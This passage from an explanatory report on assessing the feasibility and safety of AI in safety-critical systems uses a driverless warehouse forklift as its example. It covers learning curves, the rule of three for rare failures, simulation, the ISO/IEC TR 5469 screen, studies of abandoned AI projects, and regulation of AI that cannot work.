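| Keeping in lane | 4,931 | 8,192 |
| Changing lanes | 10,000 | 8,192 |
| Turning | 2,789 | 8,192 |

With all the results included, they forecast that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. But a larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours. A flat curve may therefore mean that the model is too small rather than that the task is infeasible.

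Developers can also extrapolate the wrong measure. When Naumann and colleagues let their networks steer a simulated car on a highway, the distance it travelled before leaving the road levelled off at about a kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Prediction error kept falling with much more data than that. The researchers think driving didn't improve along with prediction partly because a network that copies good drivers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

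Some learning curves don't follow a power law. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined curves for about two dozen standard methods on 72 sets of tabular data. About 14% of the curves were significantly irregular, for instance because error rose with more data. When a curve rose at some point, a power law typically fitted it more than ten times worse than it fitted curves that never rose. The share of irregular curves varied greatly by method and was 1.5% for decision trees but 58% for one kind of support vector machine.

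Forecasts for language models have a similar record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined attempts to predict large models' performance on particular tasks from the training losses of smaller models. The results closely fitted the expected straight line in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that carefully chosen performance measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity.

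Power-law forecasts tend to be optimistic, so a discouraging one is more reliable than an encouraging one, provided the team has also tried a larger model. If a team needs a 5% improvement and the forecast is 273,000 hours, it has good reason to change its plans. If the forecast is only 5,000 hours, the team should plan for perhaps twice as many.

### Rare conditions

A learning curve for average error can look good while the model remains very bad at rare cases. In the driving study, about 92% of the data showed cars keeping in lane. With 8,192 hours of data, the average error three seconds ahead was 0.91 metres, close to the 0.88 metres for lane keeping, but the error for turns was 1.73 metres.

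*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) models each group's error with a separate curve. A group's error depends mainly on the number of examples from that group, though the rest of the data helps somewhat. The overall error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by how common each group is.

If cold-store workers make up one person in 10,000, the forklift's 250,000 images will include about 25 of them. If their miss rate followed the pilot's curve and depended only on images of them, it would be 0.01 + 25^(−0.5), or 21%. That would add only 0.002 percentage points to the average, too little to notice on the overall curve. Their true miss rate would probably be lower, since they have much the same shape as other people.

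Collecting more images at random is an impractical way to fix this. The makers would need 100 million images to get 10,000 of cold-store workers, enough to bring the miss rate for those workers down to 2%. If they sent a photographer to the cold store, they would need only 10,000 extra images. Rolf and colleagues found that, when groups are equally hard to learn, even a developer who cares only about average error should give a rare group a larger share of the data than it has of the population.

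*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) sorted two million driving examples into 23 types of scenario and picked two on which its planner did badly. Doubling the examples of these two types while keeping the total constant improved performance on them by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling the examples improved it by 22.8% to 32.9%. The result is encouraging, but the method works only for conditions that somebody has identified.

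### The rule of three

Showing that a failure is rare takes a different calculation. Let p be the probability that the forklift's detector misses a person in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

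p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The forklift's error budget allows 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per encounter, so its makers need 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, independent encounters without a miss. The table assumes that each forklift meets ten people an hour and runs continuously.

| Limit on misses per encounter | Encounters without a miss | One forklift | 1,000 forklifts |
|---|---|---|---|
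| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 12.5 days | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 342 years | 125 days |

A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ will miss three people on average in 30 million encounters. It has a 95% chance of missing at least one and so failing the test. To have a 95% chance of passing, its miss rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the limit. If it misses one person, the makers need about 47 million encounters in total, with no further misses, to show that it meets the limit. If they retrain it to correct the mistake, they have a different detector and must start counting again.

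It is easy to show that a system meets a looser limit. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a threshold of 10⁻⁴ failures per item for robots that handle goods. A robot can show that it meets this threshold by handling 30,000 items without a failure.

### Aircraft software and test driving

The difficulty of collecting enough test evidence predates machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see a failure.

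They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. For one experimental program, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because testing reveals a bug only when it causes a failure, and this one almost never would. Testing is practical only for systems that receive few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 1.3 years.

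Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar argument about driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Their benchmark was the death rate for human drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars to the public. At the time, according to GlobalSpec, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

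Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, about 200 times as far. That is just short of the 275 million miles, which would be enough only if nobody had died. Waymo has also presumably changed its software many times over that distance, and its cars drive in selected areas, while the human benchmark covers all kinds of road. Its finding on injury crashes is better supported because injuries are far more common than deaths.

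Waymo's mileage is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, which was about evidence before release. Its cars have driven so many miles largely because they were already carrying passengers. A new competitor would still start with very few miles.

### Splitting the claim between components

Dividing the requirement between components that work differently can reduce the testing needed. Suppose the forklift has a camera system that misses one person in 10,000 and a laser scanner that misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same person once in ten million encounters, which meets the requirement. By the rule of three, the makers could show the two rates with 30,000 and 3,000 encounters.

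Butler and Finelli think the weak point is the assumption of independence. Discussing backup programs written by separate teams, they argued that no practical experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. In the forklift's case, suppose thick mist from the cold-store door blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 100,000. Both sensors would then miss together at least 100 times as often as the limit allows, but there is about a 72% chance that none of the 33,000 test encounters will involve the mist.

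The makers need to know how often the scanner misses the people whom the camera misses. To show that this is at most one in 1,000, they need 3,000 people whom the camera has missed, and finding that many takes 30 million ordinary encounters. They can save time by staging difficult encounters, but then they have to assume that the staged cases resemble the real ones. An argument from physics also helps, since darkness affects a camera but not a laser. But this argument covers only the causes that engineers have considered, and they could easily overlook mist.

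### Simulated encounters

Developers can run millions of encounters in a simulator without endangering anyone. If failures are very rare, even this is inefficient, because nearly every simulated encounter is uneventful. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, recommends simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Each simulated harm receives the weight

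P(s) / Q(s)

where P(s) is the probability of situation s in normal operation and Q(s) is its probability in the simulator.

For example, suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a person crouching in mist, and the detector misses 1% of such people. The makers simulate 10,000 encounters, half of them with a crouching person in mist, and see 50 misses. Each counts as 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, of a miss. The total is 0.001 misses in 10,000 encounters, which gives the correct rate of 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter. Without simulating the rare case more often and weighting the results, they would need about ten million simulated encounters to see one miss.

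Dietterich cites an example in which a search of this kind placed 57% of its samples where a runway detection system failed, compared with 0.6% for random sampling.

The method assumes that P is right. If people crouch in mist ten times as often as the makers think, the real risk is ten times their estimate, and only observation of real warehouses can correct the estimate. The method also assumes that the detector responds to simulated mist as it would to real mist. Bensalem and colleagues warn that an image can look photorealistic without being realistic in the ways that matter, and He and colleagues argue that such gaps can make simulation seriously underestimate risk. Developers can compare the simulator with reality for common situations, but they have little real data on the rarest ones, which are the reason for using a simulator.

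### Earlier evidence and staged release

The makers may be able to reuse evidence from an earlier version of the detector. If that version has gone 29 million encounters without a miss, and the new one is at least as good, another million without a miss would complete the evidence. But "at least as good" is a strong assumption for a retrained network, because copies that score the same on an ordinary test can behave quite differently in unusual conditions.

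For conventional software, engineers can also support a claim of reliability with evidence that the program may contain no faults, because a program without faults never fails however long it runs. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this argument works for learned models, in which failures are too easy to find. Even for conventional software, Littlewood thinks that anyone can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability (*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*).

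Developers could also release the system gradually. He and colleagues propose proving an upper limit on the remaining risk and then lowering it step by step. The forklift's makers could begin with 30,000 encounters without a miss, which shows a rate below 10⁻⁴, then expand to 300,000 and aim to show a rate below 10⁻⁵. But a rate just under 10⁻⁴ would mean up to 30 dangerous misses during the expansion. The early stages are therefore acceptable only if something else protects people, such as a speed low enough for a contact bumper to stop the forklift safely.

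Staged release depends on somebody noticing when the system fails to detect a person. A forklift that passes a metre from an undetected worker may leave no record unless a separate sensor logs it. The early sites also have to resemble the later ones, but a company will naturally start in its tidiest warehouses.

### Proof for part of the function

Engineers can prove some properties of a component, or build them in as hard constraints, and test only the rest. For example, they might prove that the forklift brakes whenever its laser scanner detects an object within stopping distance. Testing would then have to cover cases where the scanner misses a person, and the proof's assumptions, such as how well the tyres grip.

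A proof like this reduces testing only if the makers can deliberately produce the encounters it doesn't cover. If it rules out dangerous misses in 90% of encounters, a miss rate of up to 10⁻⁶ is acceptable in the other 10%, and showing this takes three million encounters of that kind. Collecting those naturally takes about 30 million encounters in total, as many as would be needed without the proof.

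Most learned components are also too large to prove much about. Bensalem and colleagues say that methods that calculate guaranteed bounds can handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks have millions. Dietterich suggests a more limited check on a network's behaviour between its training examples. Engineers would search between neighbouring examples for places where the output departs sharply from a straight line joining the two answers, then collect a new example there and retrain. He notes that the search method may not scale to large networks either. The method also assumes that the right answer changes smoothly between examples.

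### Assumptions that cannot be checked before release

All these methods rely on test cases that represent what the system will encounter. The National Academies conclude that some assumptions of this kind cannot be checked before deployment. They single out the novelty detector, which should raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data, and the component that detects when the system has left its operational domain.

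Engineers test a novelty detector by holding back some known unusual objects from training. The forklift's makers might leave out wheelchairs and stepladders, then count how often each sets off the alarm. They can also draw a learning curve by varying the number of unusual objects used in training. But the resulting error rate applies to unforeseen objects only if the known ones are a representative sample of them, and engineers cannot sample objects they have not thought of.

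Networks make this worse because they learn only the features they need for their training task. If every person in the training images is upright or crouching, the network may have no internal feature for a person lying flat, and the alarm may not go off. Training on more varied data makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Detecting that a system has left its domain is somewhat easier to test, because independent teams can each collect examples of conditions outside that domain.

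The makers can still decide before release what evidence would prove an assumption wrong. They might record every object that the alarm misses and a worker reports, and agree to stop the fleet if there are more than two in the first 100,000 encounters.

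## Deciding not to build, or to build something smaller

An agreement to stop the fleet protects people only once the forklifts are in use. The makers can reach a similar agreement about the results of the feasibility analysis, when the project is still easy to change or drop.

### What a negative finding should change

If the pilot suggests that the forklift's detector cannot meet its limit on missed people, the best option depends on whether the inputs lack information, the method is too weak or the makers cannot collect enough evidence.

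Adding a sensor is the natural response to missing information. A laser scanner can detect a worker whose grey suit matches the racks in every camera image. A second sensor helps less when there is too little test evidence, because the makers still have to show how often both sensors fail together.

The makers can also narrow the operational domain, as Waymo did when it took its driverless cars off freeways. If the detector fails mainly in the cold store, they can keep the forklift out of it. The forklift then has to detect the boundary reliably, and a person has to move the goods within the cold store.

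Developers can also reduce the system's authority, meaning the decisions it can make without confirmation from a person or another system. A detector too unreliable to control a driverless forklift could still warn a human driver. This helps most when the only thing missing is evidence that the detector is reliable enough, because developers can accept a higher failure rate from a detector with less authority and need fewer test encounters to show that it stays within that rate.

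Sometimes the makers can do without a learned component, as with the forklift that stops for anything taller than 20 cm. But if that forklift halts for every empty box and stays out of half the warehouse, it may move fewer pallets than a worker with a hand truck, in which case the makers should stop the project.

### Fixing the criterion before the results

A go/no-go criterion is a written rule for which results will lead a team to continue, change or stop a project. It should name the measure, the threshold, the test data, the number of attempts and the person who decides.

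The forklift's makers can work out a threshold from their budget. They need a miss rate of 1.2%, and on the pilot's learning curve the removable part of the miss rate is n^(−0.5). If they can afford at most 400,000 images, that part will still be 0.16%, so the error floor can be no higher than 1.04%. They decide to collect 160,000 images first, at which point the removable part should be 0.25%. The project is within budget only if the miss rate is then no higher than

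1.04% + 0.25% = 1.29%

In a test on 20,000 people, that is 258 misses. Chance could move the count by about 30 in either direction. The makers therefore agree to continue if there are fewer than 228 misses, redesign or stop if there are more than 288, and test more people if the count falls in between.

A team should agree on the highest acceptable miss rate before testing a detector, because after a year of work on it they can easily persuade themselves that a slightly higher rate was acceptable all along.

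Limiting the number of attempts also matters. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is 1.45%, and on this curve no amount of data will bring it down to 1.2%. In a test on only 2,000 people, the detector still has about a one-in-four chance of passing by missing 25 or fewer. If the team retrains it five times without improving it, and tests each version on new people, the chance that at least one version passes is more than 75%.

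A threshold fixed in advance can still be wrong, for instance because the engineers miscalculated the braking distance. The team should then correct it, but record the reason, get someone outside the project to agree, and test against the new threshold on new data.

### The screen in ISO/IEC TR 5469

A team can identify some unsuitable designs before running a pilot. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) gives teams a way to screen AI used in or around safety functions, such as emergency stops, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged under the same title in 2024.

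The screen first asks how the system uses AI. The forklift examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A person detector that triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses brake faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that helps write the braking software |
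| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps write a brake-wear display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often the emergency brake has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | A pallet counter on its own computer |

The next step in the screen is to classify the technology by how far existing safety methods apply to it. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods that close the gap. For Class III, developers can't identify requirements and methods that would do so. One component can span several classes. The software libraries beneath a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained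 network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

Existing methods for reducing risk are enough for Class I at every level, and for all three classes at Level D. Class II needs the extra requirements at Levels A1 to C. When ISO/IEC published the report in January 2024, it knew of no methods that would reduce risk enough for Class III at those levels. A system may continue to learn while it is running only at Level D.

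Developers of a Class III component can separate it from the safety function enough to reach Level D, replace it with simpler technology, or find new methods that move it into Class II. If they can do none of these, they shouldn't build the system.

For Class II components, developers can also add other safety measures around the AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three arrangements from a draft of the report. A conventional backup can take over when something goes wrong, or a supervisor can keep the AI's actions within safe limits. If neither is possible, several learned components can vote on the output, which helps only if they don't all make the same mistake.

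The screen leaves the developer to judge whether the risk can be reduced enough, which is the hardest part and what the feasibility analysis was meant to establish. The forklift's person detector is clearly at Level A1, but it belongs in Class II only if its makers can find methods that achieve that reduction. The screen also covers only added safety functions, so a team could complete the whole table without asking whether the forklift has to move near people. ISO/IEC lists inherently safe design as the first step in reducing risk but gives no method for using AI in it.

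A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's status page for the project, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described the standard as under development.

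### A hydrogen forecast with limited authority

Flehmig and colleagues used TR 5469 to design a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air. If a leak reaches that level, an emergency shutdown automatically closes the valves and stops the pumps, which is costly and disruptive. Existing sensors show only the current concentration, and a conventional simulation of the gas takes hours.

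Their AI system estimates how fast the hydrogen is leaking and forecasts within seconds how the cloud will spread. Operators see the forecast with its margin of uncertainty and can act before the gas reaches the limit. The average error in predicted concentration was a little under twice the precision of the sensors. But the data came from experiments in an open-ended rectangular channel, because the researchers knew of no open dataset from inside a ship.

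The forecast cannot block the shutdown, which runs on a separate conventional controller. The researchers therefore put the AI at Level D, where existing methods are enough. But they want operators to use the forecasts to avoid emergency shutdowns. In TR 5469, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act is an example of Level C. By that example, the forecaster belongs at Level C. It would then have to meet extra requirements if it is in Class II. If it is in Class III, no sufficient methods were known in 2024.

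The separation is still valuable because a wrong forecast doesn't affect the automatic shutdown. But an operator who sees a reassuring forecast may wait longer before closing a valve by hand. Giving a system less authority reduces its effect on safety, but its mistakes can still cause harm through people who act on its advice.

### Why developers abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations decide not to build AI systems, or stop building or using them. They drew six categories of reasons from about 160 academic, industry and other sources, then applied these to two sets of cases. The first was 91 abandoned systems they found in a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. The second came from a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems and five that they thought their organisations should have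 abandoned but didn't.

| Reason | Repository cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, employees or the public | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Development difficulties | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Cost and other resources | 4 | 9 |

A case can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases. Some repository counts in the paper's text differ from those in the table. The largest difference is for organisational dynamics, which has 10 in the table and 3 in the text.

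The table has no separate row for safety or infeasibility. Unsafe use is one of ten concerns under ethics. Two others, discrimination and privacy, each came up in about half of the repository cases. Infeasibility falls mostly under development difficulties, which also include problems such as low adoption in a pilot. Development difficulties came up in 14 of the 17 survey cases, though not necessarily all of these involved infeasibility. Resources and organisation came up in nine cases each, and law in one. In the repository, law came up more often than development difficulties.

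The two columns differ largely because the researchers found their cases in different ways. The repository collects public controversies, and 85% of its abandoned systems were already in use. The survey reached more projects that ended early, but it was small and relied on volunteers. Stated reasons can also be incomplete. Critics had accused Stanford's language model Alpaca of spreading misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, the university publicly cited only the cost of maintaining the model when it withdrew it.

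Some teams recognised a feasibility problem much earlier than others. One respondent's team wanted to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuses, but gave up while still defining the problem because it was hard to find out which vessels were committing them. Two other teams also had trouble establishing the right answers, but trained models before giving up. Most respondents said they had no formal process for deciding whether to build. A go/no-go criterion might have saved some of them time, but the study did not compare teams with and without one.

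These early difficulties fit the larger survey by Kalinowski and colleagues, described above. Practitioners in that survey often blamed failed projects on trouble understanding the problem, though they may have been more willing to blame a vague brief than their own model.

### Laws against systems that cannot work

A company may still sell an infeasible system if its customers can't tell that it doesn't work. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) argues for regulating "Impossible AI", meaning systems for tasks that no AI could ever perform. His examples include judging personality from faces and predicting where crimes will happen. Regulators usually respond to a flawed system by demanding less bias or more transparency, but Sharma warns that discussing emotion recognition only in terms of bias can make the idea that it works seem legitimate.

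The US cities of Oakland and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing, and police in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago shelved some of their systems. Most critics objected to biased or poor results, and few called the task impossible. In 2024, a group of Democratic lawmakers asked the Justice Department to stop funding such systems unless they were proven not to discriminate and to meet standards of effectiveness and accuracy. Their request resembles a go/no-go criterion that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system.

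The European Union went further in its AI Act and banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education. According to Sharma, the first draft mainly required companies to tell people when they used it, but civil society groups argued that this would legitimise a practice with little scientific basis. The final Act also has broad exemptions for law enforcement. If emotion recognition were impossible, it would be no more use to the police than to an employer, so the final text probably reflects political compromise and concern for workers and students as much as science.

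Deciding what counts as impossible is difficult. Sharma deliberately leaves the question open and uses examples that other critics have already called invalid. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, recommended banning emotion analysis and similar techniques in federal law enforcement but opposed a complete ban, because the research might still produce something valuable. A broad ban could cover feasible tasks, such as detecting smiles, as well as infeasible ones, such as detecting happiness.

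Requiring proof avoids some of these problems because lawmakers don't have to decide in advance what is impossible. But the proof has to come from good data. To evaluate predictive policing, for example, a regulator would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on police records, such as a survey of victims.

### How long a negative finding holds

A ban or a decision to stop may soon be out of date if the problem is a weak method, because AI improves so fast. In the driving study described earlier, for example, switching to a larger network greatly reduced the data needed. ISO/IEC's conclusion about Class III likewise applies only to the methods known at publication.

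The objection fails when the inputs lack the necessary information, because a newer network will have the same problem. A better model trained on biased police records may even reproduce the pattern of patrols more accurately.

| Finding | Good reason to reopen it | Poor reason |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs lack the information | A new sensor or record, or a different task | A larger model |
| The method is too weak | A better model, or much more training data | More time with the same model and data |
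| The evidence is too limited | Many more test encounters, or a safeguard that permits a looser limit | A higher average score on an ordinary test |

A team can also be wrong about which row it is in, because estimates of the Bayes error can be too high. The feasibility tool Snoopy, for example, may give a lower estimate once a newer network keeps a detail that older ones discarded, even though the true limit for those inputs hasn't changed. A team relying on an estimate should therefore repeat it when much better networks appear. This isn't necessary if engineers have shown that two different situations produce the same input.

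Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations state the conditions for returning to an abandoned project. Among their respondents, the team studying fishing vessels would reconsider if it could partner closely with organisations in the field, which might supply the missing information about offenders. Another respondent wanted "more time", which would help only if the project had been short of time.

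Rechecking a weak method can take little work. The forklift's makers could keep the pilot images, try each major new model on them, and save a fresh set of test images for any model that looks promising. Lawmakers could similarly let a company apply for an exemption from a ban if it has a new source of information and passes a test fixed in advance.

### The harm of not building

Deciding not to build a system can also lead to injuries. Suppose human forklift drivers dangerously fail to notice a person in one encounter in a million, and a new detector does so in one in five million, which is twice its limit. A thousand forklifts, each meeting ten people an hour around the clock, have about 88 million encounters a year, so the drivers would have about 88 dangerous misses and the detector about 18. Rejecting the detector for exceeding its limit would mean about 70 more dangerous misses a year.

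The makers could instead require the detector to be safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, they could show this with three million encounters without a miss, a tenth of the number needed for the original limit. But a detector this good would have only about a 55% chance of completing that test without a miss, so the makers should plan for a longer one.

The makers have to compare the system with the best practical alternative, which may be a fence or a lower speed limit rather than the present drivers. They also have to check who bears the remaining risk. If most of the 18 misses involved cold-store workers, those workers could be in more danger than before, even though the total had fallen.

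Pressure can distort the decision in either direction. A cautious regulator may give too little weight to the workers a driverless forklift would save, because people can't identify them as they can a worker it injures. Customers can push for a system despite its risks. One of Chappidi and Singh's respondents warned a client that a system might invent lease details, but the client still preferred a product with AI in it.

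A smaller system can provide some of the benefit while the makers collect evidence. If the detector only warned human drivers, and its warnings prevented half of their dangerous misses, there would be 44 fewer a year. The forklifts could also record every time a driver braked for somebody the detector had missed, and the makers could train the next version on those examples.
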